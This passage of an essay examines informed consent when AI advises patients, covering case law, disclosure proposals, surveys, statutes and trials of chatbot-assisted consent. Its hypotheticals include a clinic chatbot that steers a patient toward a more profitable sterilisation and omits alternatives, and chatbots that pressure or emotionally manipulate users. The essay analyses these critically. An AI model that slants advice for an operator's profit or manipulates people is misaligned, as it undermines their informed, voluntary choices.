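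The rule does not protect the clinic if it leaves out the implant. A responsible body of doctors would be unlikely to call an implant unreasonable for a healthy 29-year-old who asked about long-term contraception, and the clinic's lower profit on it is not a clinical reason. The case is harder when software narrows the options itself. The court protected the clinical judgment of a doctor who had considered ten treatments and ruled out six. If a model shows the doctor only four, she has made no judgment about the other six and may not know that the model evaluated them. A court could reasonably refuse to extend the protection to that situation.

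### Causation

Under the American rule, as Cohen describes it, a patient seeking damages must prove that the doctor withheld a material risk, that the risk materialised, and that disclosure would have led her, or a prudent person in her position, to decide differently. A doctor who conceals a serious risk therefore owes no damages if the operation goes well. The claim also fails if an exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor from disclosing the risk.

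Courts differ over whether to ask what the patient or a prudent person would have chosen if properly informed. The judges in *Canterbury v. Spence* asked what a prudent person would have chosen, because they did not want to rely on the patient's own account, which comes after the injury and may reflect "hindsight and bitterness". They treated the patient's testimony as relevant but not decisive. In Mrs Montgomery's case, the British judges asked what she would probably have done.

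The answer also depends on which risk the doctor should have disclosed. The trial judge asked whether Mrs Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean if she had known of the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, and decided that she would not. The UK Supreme Court said he should have asked about the much larger risk of shoulder dystocia. The doctor's own evidence was that she did not mention this risk because Mrs Montgomery would then have requested a caesarean, and that evidence became the best proof that the doctor's silence had caused the harm.

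Causation would be a serious obstacle to a claim about undisclosed AI. Suppose the woman wants a child at 38 and then learns that a model chose the operation. Her injury is the loss of her fertility, and she would have to show that she would have refused the operation if she had known about the model. The clinic would point out that she had said she wanted no children. She would have a much better case if the clinic had hidden the option of an implant from her, since the implant would have met her original need and preserved her fertility.

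### Whether the use of AI is a material fact

Cohen starts with the example of a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over monitoring. The doctor explains the risks well but doesn't mention that an AI system suggested the operation. In Cohen's reading of American case law, the doctor would generally not be liable for that omission. Informed consent claims usually concern the risks of a procedure, so Cohen looks for analogies in three less common kinds of case.

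Courts disagree about whether surgeons must disclose their experience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a surgeon should have told a patient how little experience he had with a difficult brain operation that left her quadriplegic. Most courts have refused to follow the ruling because they regard only information about the procedure itself as material.

Patients have had more success in court when someone other than the surgeon they agreed to performed the operation. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man asked for a particular surgeon, and two colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's highest court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. The case is a fairly good analogy for a robot that makes the incision, but a weaker one for software that advises the surgeon.

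Cohen's remaining analogy is to a doctor's undisclosed financial interest, as in *Moore v. Regents of California*, where a doctor planned to develop a cell line from his patient's spleen. Some courts have accepted claims based on such interests. The analogy fits the woman's case well, because the clinic profits from the choice its chatbot recommends.

Cohen also identifies situations in which a court might be readier to require disclosure, though none is certain:

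- the patient asks whether AI was involved
- the system is especially opaque
- it has an outsized role in the decision
- its purpose is to cut costs rather than improve the patient's health.

Asking questions may protect a patient less than it should. At least one court rejected an informed consent claim from a patient whose surgeon had misled her when she asked about his qualifications, and suggested that she might sue for fraud instead. The woman's strongest point on this list is the chatbot's outsized role, because it took her history, recommended the operation and obtained her signature before any clinician met her. A later chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024), bases its own proposal on shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient weigh the options together.

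### The case against a duty to disclose

Many bioethicists think doctors have a moral duty to disclose the use of AI even where the law does not require it. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects that view for tools that support a clinician's decision and do not change after approval.

Defenders of a duty to disclose AI use often appeal to risk, since a model may fail in a new hospital or perform worse for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that a hospital should not use an unsafe tool, or should give it only a narrow role, and that asking patients to accept the danger moves responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer. Hatherley also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.

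Another argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI and cannot exercise that right unless they know AI is involved. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who make this argument, base the right on patients' rational concerns about where AI may take society. Hatherley finds this basis too broad, because patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control treatment costs, but have no right to opt out of it. Hospitals would also have to run separate scanners without machine learning for patients who refused AI, perhaps with worse results.

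The argument closest to the legal tests is that the use of AI is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that patients' reactions do not determine what doctors must tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would not therefore have to disclose their sexuality. Hatherley also borrows Cohen's comparison of a model's output to a half-remembered lecture or the results of a doctor's last 30 patients, which also influence advice without anyone mentioning them. A final objection is that distrusting algorithms even when they do better is irrational, and the legal test is based on a reasonable patient.

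These replies do not fully answer the materiality argument. A model's involvement may affect whether the advice is right, whereas a doctor's sexuality does not. A patient who doesn't know how well a model performs for people like her is not irrational to ask. Hatherley is more persuasive about blame. A hospital that prints "we use AI" on every form could later argue that patients had accepted whatever the AI did.

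Defenders of disclosure also appeal to autonomy, because models have values built into them. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritised treatments that extend life over those that preserve its quality. Hatherley thinks such built-in values do little harm if the clinician knows what they are and still discusses the options with the patient. The sterilisation clinic does not satisfy that condition, because its surgeon meets the woman on the day of the operation and works from a summary. On Hatherley's view, the clinic's fault would be giving the chatbot so large a role, and disclosing its use would not correct that.

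There is still little evidence on how people react to AI. Hatherley found no evidence that people avoid professionals who use algorithms, as opposed to avoiding the algorithms themselves. In an experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 people imagined they were patients and watched a technician scan a leg for blood clots. They rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI system monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. How the AI was used also affected their stated willingness to use the technician again. The participants weren't deciding about a real scan, but the results suggest that patients' confidence depends on how AI is used as well as whether it is used.

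### Two proposals for when to tell patients

Mello and colleagues (2025), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, require disclosure of some uses of AI but not all. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, quotes their two factors for deciding: how serious the physical risk is, and how much meaningful opportunity patients have to act on what they learn.

Suppose a surgeon had advised the woman in person and relied on a model without saying so. Both factors would favour telling her. The operation is permanent, and she could respond by choosing the implant or asking for an opinion that did not rely on the model. A patient whose MRI machine uses AI to sharpen the image has much less reason to know, especially if the hospital has no other machine. But a hospital could reduce what it has to disclose by offering no alternative, because its patients would then have less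 opportunity to act. The framework also leaves out the man with the pension, who could lose £150,000 without any physical risk.

In a *Michigan Law Review* note, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a non-human judgment is itself a material fact under the *Canterbury* test. The main example is radiology, where software can determine which scans a radiologist reads first and what she looks for in them. Rodriguez proposes that doctors be required to acknowledge AI once it goes beyond being a background tool and takes a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, so that patients know who or what exercised authority over their care. Doctors would not have to explain how the system works, and patients would have no right to veto it or demand a human alternative.

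In support, Rodriguez points out that courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as relevant when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Cohen read many similar cases as weak support for a duty to disclose, partly because most courts do not require surgeons to disclose even their inexperience. Rodriguez's proposal is therefore better understood as a case for changing the law than as a description of it. The threshold would also be hard to apply, because a program that moves a scan to the bottom of the radiologist's queue may influence a diagnosis more than one that writes a paragraph the radiologist ignores.

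The hidden model in the surgeon's office would easily meet this threshold. In the original case, the woman already knows she is talking to a chatbot, so she would learn nothing new from an acknowledgment. Rodriguez's rule would help her only if the acknowledgment also made clear that no clinician had considered her case before she signed.

### What patients want to know and what doctors report

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Ashoo reports that 16 per cent said their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care. 37 per cent thought that none had, and 46 per cent did not know. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of doctors, 81 per cent said they used AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023.

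The difference between 81 and 16 per cent does not show that doctors kept AI from 65 per cent of patients. The Association listed 17 uses, including summaries of research, discharge instructions and billing. A doctor who used AI only for billing would count, although her patients might not consider that part of their care. The 81 per cent also includes 9 per cent who were not sure which of the uses their practices had adopted. The two surveys also count different people, since one doctor treats many patients and may use AI for only a few of them. Still, nearly half of the adults in the Pew survey could not say whether AI had been used in their care, which suggests that patients seldom hear about it.

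Pew also asked which uses people would want to know about:

| Use of AI | Want to know |
|---|---|
| Analysing scans or making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Refilling a prescription | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

These answers show that most people want to be told when AI is used, but not that every use is legally material. For example, few of the 56 per cent would refuse an operation because software had scheduled it.

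A stronger sign that information is material is that people act differently once they know it. *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Travis Gilly, who cites such a result for AI systems that record and write up appointments. Consent fell from 81.6 to 55.3 per cent when patients learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies had a commercial interest. These patients were deciding only whether to be recorded, so the drop may not carry over to surgery. But it suggests that specific facts about a system can matter to people who would consent if told only that AI was involved.

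### Which facts would change the woman's decision

A clinic could disclose several facts about an AI adviser, and some would be much more useful to the woman than others.

Telling her that AI was used would add very little, because she can see the chat window. The law would probably not require it, since a doctor need not tell patients what they already know. Disclosure matters more when the AI's advice reaches a patient through a doctor.

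If a program reads a patient's X-rays, its error rate for patients like her could decide whether she consents. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that consent procedures should change because medical AI probably encodes the unequal care that people of colour have received. An average error rate could hide that inequality from the patients it affects most. The error rate of recommendations to sterilise is harder to measure, because no later test shows that a recommendation was wrong. For a childless woman considering sterilisation, the nearest substitute is the regret rate among childless women of her age, and studies disagree about that rate.

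A patient choosing a contraceptive has reason to know what objective a chatbot was given, because the objective can change its recommendation. A chatbot designed to find the most reliable method may have a legitimate reason to recommend sterilisation, while one designed to keep her options open would probably suggest the implant. If she knew the objective, she could discount the advice or ask for a recommendation based on a different one. She would have even more reason to know if the operator had built the system to sell operations, although the warning might not protect her from being persuaded.

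Learning that the clinic profits more from the operation would probably influence the patient more than anything else on the list, because it would give her a reason to seek a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain. Existing case law also supports disclosing this more strongly than any other item.

It would help a patient to know whether a clinician had reviewed the AI's recommendation. If none had, she could ask to see one before the day of the operation. Being told only that a clinician had reviewed it would be less useful, because that could mean anything from reading the full conversation to glancing at the summary.

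### What American statutes require

No national rule in the United States requires doctors to disclose every use of AI in a patient's care, and state laws differ. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on certain patient communications produced by generative AI. Ashoo explains that the requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exception gives clinics a reason to have someone check messages, but a patient may never learn that AI wrote a message that a doctor approved in seconds. Texas law more broadly requires providers to disclose any use of AI in relation to a health care service or treatment.

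Illinois has stricter rules for a narrower field. In August 2025 it became the first state to regulate AI in therapy. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the statute requires disclosure of the specific tool and its purpose. A line about AI in a general intake form does not count as consent. But the legislature left physicians out of the definition that triggers these duties, so the duties apply to a psychiatric nurse but not to a psychiatrist. Gilly argues that this exemption was deliberate and that no other law fills the gap. Many people see an ordinary doctor to discuss anxiety and adjust psychiatric medication, and these doctors are exempt too. Texas, by contrast, expressly allows its public hospitals to use the kind of one-line notice that Illinois rejects.

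The Illinois statute would not help the woman, because she is having surgery and her surgeon is a physician. In California the clinic would probably have to label the chatbot's messages, because no clinician reads them before she does, and in Texas it would have to disclose its use of AI. She would not learn from either notice that the clinic earns more from the operation. For that disclosure, she would have to rely on the older cases about doctors' financial interests.

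## Whether people understand what they agree to, and whether AI explanations help

A clinic can tell the woman every material fact and still leave her with a false idea of what the operation does. Researchers have measured how often this happens, both when people accept terms online and when they consent to surgery. Some now hope AI can explain a decision better than a printed form or a hurried doctor.

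### Online terms that almost nobody reads

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up to NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. A quick-join button let students skip the privacy policy, and 74 per cent used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read at normal speed. Every student saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to pass users' data to their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 per cent accepted the terms.

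In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of each website they visited, even if they read each policy only once. The average policy among 75 popular websites took ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and internet traffic figures suggested that an American visited about 1,462 different sites a year (1,462 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 244). McDonald and Cranor valued that time at roughly $781 billion for the whole country.

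In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study tested an idea some economists used to hold, that it doesn't matter much if most buyers skip the terms. They reasoned that sellers can't tell who is reading, so they have to offer everyone decent terms to keep the few careful buyers. But a seller would hardly notice losing as few customers as the study found reading.

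These studies concern free accounts and inexpensive software, where skipping the terms is usually sensible. The man with the pension has £150,000 at stake and would probably read more than a student joining NameDrop. But his provider couldn't tell from his tap on the screen whether he had read the contract. Someone would have to ask him to find out whether he understood that he can't get the pot back.

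### What patients understand and remember

Patients have more reason to pay attention than software shoppers, and usually have a doctor to explain things, but many still don't understand what they agree to. *Study: Patients Overestimate Benefits of PCI* (2019), in the trade magazine Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, reports on people who had a narrowed heart artery opened with a catheter. More than 40 per cent admitted that they did not understand or remember what they had been told about the procedure. Many also wrongly believed that it would cure their heart disease. The 40 per cent includes only patients who knew they were confused, so the share with a serious misunderstanding may be higher.

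Poor memory does not prove that consent failed, because a patient who can't name a risk six months later may have understood it well when she signed. The belief in a cure is more worrying, because anyone who held it before the procedure had misjudged its benefits. People who still thought sterilisation was reversible after reviewing the American consent form had similarly misjudged what they stood to lose.

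The setting of consent discussions also makes it harder for patients to understand what they agree to. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49 per cent said they finished these discussions in ten minutes or less. Patients often have the discussion on the morning of the operation, sometimes with a junior doctor who has never performed the procedure.

Changing the format can improve understanding. *Alternative Means of Informed Consent in Cardiology* compared a video with a paper form for Italian patients awaiting coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries that uses injected dye. Patients who watched the video scored higher on questions about the procedure and also felt that they understood it better. Measuring both was useful because a polished video could easily raise patients' confidence without raising their knowledge.

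Even a trial with a proper knowledge test can have other weaknesses. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* describes a trial that scored patients on seven true-or-false statements, so someone who guessed every answer would get three or four right on average. The researchers also assigned patients by date of surgery, showing the video to everyone who had the operation between April and August 2023 and using later patients as the comparison group. Anything else that changed at the hospital in the meantime could have affected the scores.

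A method called teach-back tests understanding during the conversation. The doctor explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in her own words, and corrects whatever she got wrong. If the woman's surgeon asked only whether she understood, she would probably say yes. He might instead ask what she would do if she wanted a child at 38. If she said she would have the operation reversed, he would know which part to explain again.

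The evidence for this approach is fairly good. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review in which all three spoken interventions that used teach-back or a test with feedback improved comprehension, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. A separate review found better early comprehension in 21 of 30 surgical studies. Results for later recall were less consistent, but a patient's understanding at the time of the decision matters more for consent.

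### Whether mandated disclosure can work

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think better forms won't solve the problem. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), which they developed into the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they call mandated disclosure one of the most common regulatory techniques in American law and perhaps the least successful. Their examples include mortgages, website terms and informed consent to medical treatment.

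Their main argument is that disclosure depends on too many things going right. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, and the doctor or firm has to state them properly. The person then has to notice, read, understand, remember and use the information. If each of those last five steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of people would complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying the form doesn't remove the difficulty, because complicated choices can't be described both briefly and fully. Even a form that is manageable on its own is one of many that people have to read. And many people would rather get advice from someone who knows more than study the data and decide for themselves. Disclosure rules are also very easy for legislators to pass, so they can take the place of rules that would protect people better, and a firm that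 has printed the required warning can use it as a defence.

Critics reply that these failures come from bad design and bad timing. In *TMI?* (2015), his review of the book, Ryan Bubb argued that the best way to design disclosure was still an open question. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse's experiment in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011) supports this reply. They worked with an American chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans that last until the borrower's next payday, and printed information on the envelopes that held the borrowers' cash. One version showed how the fees added up in dollars over several months, beside the cost of the same debt on a credit card. Borrowing fell by about 11 per cent over the next four months. The message was short, reached people while they were dealing with the loan, and addressed a mistake many of them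 were making.

Most of the borrowers kept borrowing as before, though, and the experiment depended on people returning for more loans. Someone who read the envelope after taking one loan could decide against the next. The woman at the clinic will be sterilised only once, and the man will probably hand over his pension pot only once, so neither can use what they learn in a later decision.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are persuasive about documents that firms hand over and never discuss. The results for teach-back and interactive tools are evidence against the stronger claim that informing people is hopeless, but those methods involve questions and corrections, which until recently required paying for a professional's time. A chatbot could hold such a conversation with every patient, at any hour and for as long as the patient liked, at almost no cost. It could also give people the advice that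 Ben-Shahar and Schneider say people prefer, which makes it important to know who designed that advice.

### Trials of AI explanations

In *Inform the uninformed* (2023), researchers built a chatbot called Rumi to handle consent for an online survey about social media. Rumi went through the consent form section by section, answered questions, and recorded whether the person agreed. Compared with people who got an ordinary form, those who used Rumi read the form better, felt on more equal terms with the researchers, and gave better answers to the survey. Agreeing to a survey is a low-stakes decision, but the result suggests that a conversation can get people to engage with text they would otherwise skip.

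Much of the research on AI and medical consent does not test patients. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Eighteen assessed how well chatbots answered common questions from patients, mostly by asking experts to grade the answers. Another ten examined consent documents written or edited by AI. Only five studied AI as part of obtaining consent. The reviewers count three randomised trials, but their table lists a fourth, which tested an AI-based decision aid for people with knee arthritis. The three that used ChatGPT or its underlying model dealt with angiography, vasectomy and knee replacement.

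*Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that AI can improve understanding. In this trial, some patients got the usual explanation from a doctor, while others put their questions to GPT-3. According to Dababneh and colleagues, the patients who used AI understood the risks significantly better (P < 0.001), but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed the benefit. Their review doesn't give the size of the improvement, and the P value shows only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

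**Vasectomy.** The vasectomy trial is the closest to the woman's decision, because the operation is meant to sterilise a man permanently. In *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025) assigned nine men to a normal consultation plus ChatGPT and nine to the consultation alone. Providers rated the ChatGPT users' understanding at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the others, and the ChatGPT users' consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.

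Those ratings are clinicians' impressions, and no test of what the men knew was reported. A patient who has learned the right terms from a chatbot may sound well informed but still believe that a vasectomy is easy to reverse. Each group had only nine men, so one or two unusual patients could have changed the result. Veeva's *Utility of ChatGPT in Pre-Vasectomy Counselling in an Office Based Setting*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same trial, lists 40 planned participants and no randomisation, whereas the published abstract reports 18 participants and random assignment. Dababneh and colleagues still cite the trial in their discussion as evidence that patients understood more.

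Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomised 60 knee replacement patients at a Chinese hospital, of whom 55 completed the study. Their average age was nearly 73. In the ChatGPT group, a doctor listened to each patient's question and shortened it to 20 words or fewer, an assistant typed it in, and the doctor then checked and interpreted the answer. After giving consent, these patients scored 10.48 on a standard anxiety scale, compared with 12.75 in the control group. They rated their preoperative education 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.43 in the control group.

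Gan and colleagues also wanted to know whether ChatGPT would improve patients' understanding, but they measured comprehension with a single question, answered on a scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", instead of a knowledge test. Lower anxiety doesn't show better understanding either, since a patient who has just grasped that an infection could mean more surgery might well feel worse. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the AI, because the patients knew which group they were in and watched a doctor look up an answer to each of their questions. In a letter to the journal, *Comments on “ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty”*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added that the result might depend on how experienced the doctors were at interpreting ChatGPT's replies.

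Patients' reports of their own understanding are hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80 per cent of people surveyed said they understood the trial better after reading the summary. But the model made mistakes when it went beyond the original text, and a reader who believed one could sincerely report that the summary had helped.

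One of the three trials found better understanding of risks, but it did not concern an irreversible operation. The vasectomy and knee trials are compatible with an improvement but do not demonstrate one. All three used models that are now several generations old, and current ones would probably explain the same procedures more accurately. There is little sign of better trials, however. Koliou and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and describe the evidence on AI-assisted consent as mainly simulations and analyses of documents. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of digital consent, eight of them about AI, and concluded that digital tools can improve understanding but that AI did not yet seem suitable without medical oversight.

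### Simpler forms that say less about risk

Rewriting consent forms looks like a safer job for AI, because a doctor can check the text before any patient sees it. Researchers usually judge the rewritten forms with a readability formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a reader would need. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, so shortening a sentence can improve its score even if the change makes it false.

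AI text isn't always easier to read. The best chatbot in one comparison covered by Dababneh and colleagues answered patients' questions at a grade 10.6 reading level, when the recommended level is grade 8 or below. In another study, asking ChatGPT to simplify its answers lowered them from grade 12.2 to 7.5 with little loss of quality. For consent documents, the reviewers report that AI lowered the reading grade by 10 to 47 per cent in every study but one. However, they reverse the result of *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release* (Brock, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which found that ChatGPT's text needed grade 12.3 and the existing leaflet only grade 7.5. Surgeons may still have had a reason to use ChatGPT's text, because it scored 71 out of 80 for quality and the leaflet scored 62.

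*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined what might be lost when a consent form is simplified. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite the liver surgery consent forms of seven South Korean hospitals for a seventh-grade reader while keeping all the essential information. The new forms were 30 per cent shorter, and the share of difficult words fell from 77 to 49 per cent. Liver specialists then scored the originals and the rewrites without knowing which was which.

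The average score for describing risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92 out of 3, and the score for overall impression fell from 2.21 to 1.71. With only seven forms, neither drop was statistically significant in a simple comparison of the averages (P = 0.06 for risk and 0.13 for overall impression). Both were significant in a second analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals and between raters (P = 0.01 and 0.03). Scores for benefits and alternatives did not change significantly in either analysis.

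ChatGPT generally kept the list of complications but cut what the forms said about them. For example, the passages on liver failure and ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) lost details about how serious these complications can be and how doctors manage them. Patients need some idea of how serious a risk is to decide whether to accept it. However, the specialists did not identify outright omissions. They complained that the text seemed oversimplified and less professional, so part of the drop may reflect a dislike of plain writing. The rewrite raised the overall impression score from 1.5 to 2.5 at the hospital whose original form scored lowest on that measure.

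No patient read either version. Someone who understands most of a less detailed form may learn more than someone who gives up halfway through a thorough one, but only testing patients could show whether they do. Koliou and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI-written consent documents in general. None of the studies they examined showed that such a document improved patients' comprehension.

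The scoring system can also favour the AI. *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written opening summaries of four research consent forms with the human versions. The AI summaries scored 91 per cent for "understandability" and the human ones 67 per cent. But the scores came from a checklist of whether the text included certain statements, such as the purpose of the study, and the researchers had used the same checklist to instruct the model. All eight scorers were co-authors. The checklist also gives a point for avoiding numerical comparisons of risk. A sterilisation form would lose that point if it compared the regret rates of younger and older women, even though a 29-year-old needs that kind of information.

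### What chatbots leave out

When a chatbot talks to patients directly, nobody edits its answers before patients read them. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok for everything a patient would need to know before consenting to each of six cancer operations. Three surgeons graded the 24 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Gemini scored highest, with 72 out of 80, and DeepSeek lowest, with 47.

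The surgeons found a few factual errors, including Grok's mention of a "rectal feeding tube" after an operation on the gullet. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but omissions may be harder to fix. Apart from citing sources, all four chatbots scored lowest on describing what would happen if the patient did not have the operation. Only one of the 24 answers, in which ChatGPT offered to help explain a pathology report, tried to find out what the patient understood.

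This is partly because Sidhu's prompt was a request for information, not for a conversation. An operator could instruct its chatbot to use teach-back, but a patient who opens a general chatbot the night before surgery is likely to type something much like Sidhu's prompt.

### Delegating the conversation to a chatbot

Surgeons already delegate much of the consent conversation to junior doctors, who may be tired, have only ten minutes and know little about the operation. In *Consent-GPT* (2024), Jemima Allen, Brian Earp and colleagues asked whether surgeons could ethically delegate it to a language model instead, and concluded that in some situations this might serve patients better than current practice. The model would be able to explain the procedure, answer questions in the patient's language for as long as the patient wanted, and keep a complete record.

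A later experiment, *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, tested what the public thinks of the idea. In it, 376 people in Britain read the same conversation, written by GPT-4, about removing a patient's gallbladder. Some believed the patient was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor and some to an app called Consent-GPT.

| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
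| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| Support for suing over a complication the patient was told about (median, 0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over a complication the patient was not told about (median, 0–100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most participants accepted the chatbot's version as valid, but many would not have been happy with it. To keep the scenarios realistic, the researchers gave patients either ten minutes with a doctor on the morning of surgery or access to the chatbot for two weeks beforehand. Participants rated the chatbot process lower even though it gave the patient far more time to think and ask questions. Public opinion is useful for predicting complaints, but these ratings don't show which patient would understand more. The same article cites earlier research in which lay people judged consent mainly by whether a person could decide well,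 and less by whether she had the facts.

### Who answers for errors

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the chatbot can't be responsible. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* assumes that software provides information and keeps the record, while a clinician assesses the patient's capacity, checks that the choice is voluntary and is responsible for the consent as a whole. Koliou and colleagues hold clinicians and institutions responsible for any system they select, configure or approve, and want patients to be able to identify who is responsible. They add that saying a human is "in the loop" isn't enough.

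It is less clear how a surgeon could fulfil that responsibility. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which spinal surgeons assessed ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions. Although 86 per cent of the surgeons considered the answers satisfactory, 1.3 per cent of the answers contained serious medical errors. At that rate, a patient who asked 20 questions would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one seriously wrong answer, if the errors were independent. Newer models should have a much lower rate. But even at a rate of one in a thousand, a system used by every hospital would mislead many patients, who would have no way of telling which answers were wrong.

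A surgeon could catch such errors by reading every transcript, but that would use up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. If she doesn't read them, she vouches for conversations she hasn't seen. It would be more practical for her to do a short teach-back herself on the few facts that matter most. Before the sterilisation, she would check that the woman understands that the operation is permanent, that an implant would also prevent pregnancy, and that some women later regret the choice. If the chatbot had misled the woman about any of these, her answers would probably reveal it, and the surgeon would not need to find the sentence that caused the mistake.

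This would work only if the surgeon did it early enough for the woman to change her mind comfortably. In the example, they meet on the day of the operation, when she has already arranged time off and may have changed into a gown. A surgeon who discovered a serious misunderstanding then should postpone the operation, but both would feel some pressure to clear it up quickly and go ahead.

### When the explainer favours an option

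The Consent-GPT proposal assumes that a patient and a surgeon have already discussed surgery and that the system's job is to explain it. The clinic's chatbot also recommended the sterilisation. Koliou and colleagues propose five levels of safeguards for AI in surgical care, based on how much a system influences the decision. A chatbot that answers questions from an approved leaflet is at level three. If it also passes on an individual risk estimate from a separate, validated model, it is at level four, and if it ranks the treatments, it is at level five. The system's most influential function determines its level, so the clinic could not call its chatbot an educational tool just because most of the conversation consisted of explanations. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

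Koliou and colleagues also want the explainer to be neutral. It should not present surgery as the default, hide value judgments in the way it ranks options, or use persuasive design to serve an institution's preferences. Operators may find this hard, because a text can lean one way without anyone intending it. In a study that Dababneh and colleagues describe, ChatGPT's leaflets about pain medication had a more positive tone than the traditional leaflets, which used more negative and serious language. A positive tone might encourage people to keep reading, but it could also make a risk seem smaller.

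Comprehension tests are poor at detecting this kind of slant. Suppose the clinic's chatbot describes sterilisation first and at length, gives the implant one accurate sentence about irregular bleeding, and asks the woman ten factual questions. She could answer all ten correctly and still have a lopsided picture of her options. A better test would compare the choices of patients who used the chatbot with those of similar patients who used a neutral decision aid. If both groups knew the same facts but far more of the chatbot's users chose sterilisation, the clinic would have to explain why.

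Teach-back has a similar weakness when the seller runs it. The clinic earns more if the woman passes, so it has a reason to ask easy questions and accept vague answers. The man's pension provider could ask him whether he understands that the annuity will pay him for life, record his "yes", and never ask whether he knows that another insurer might pay him more because of his heart condition.

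## When persuasion makes consent invalid

Informed consent requires that a person understands the decision and that nobody else controls it. The man with the pension could score full marks on a fair test about annuities and still have bought one only because the chatbot kept pressing him until he gave in. Philosophers and judges developed their tests for control by thinking about doctors, salespeople, husbands and parents, and some of those tests are hard to apply to software.

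### From coercion to persuasion

Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, rank forms of influence by how far they control the person. Coercion, such as a threat too serious to resist, controls the person completely and makes consent invalid. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence the person can assess, and does not control her at all. Manipulation falls between the two, so some manipulated choices are free enough to count as consent and others are not.

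The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes an example of a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it anyway, because the doctor will be upset if he refuses and he wants to stay on good terms. He could say no, but it would be awkward. A chatbot that had been warm for forty messages could put the woman at the clinic in a similar position by sounding disappointed when she mentioned the implant.

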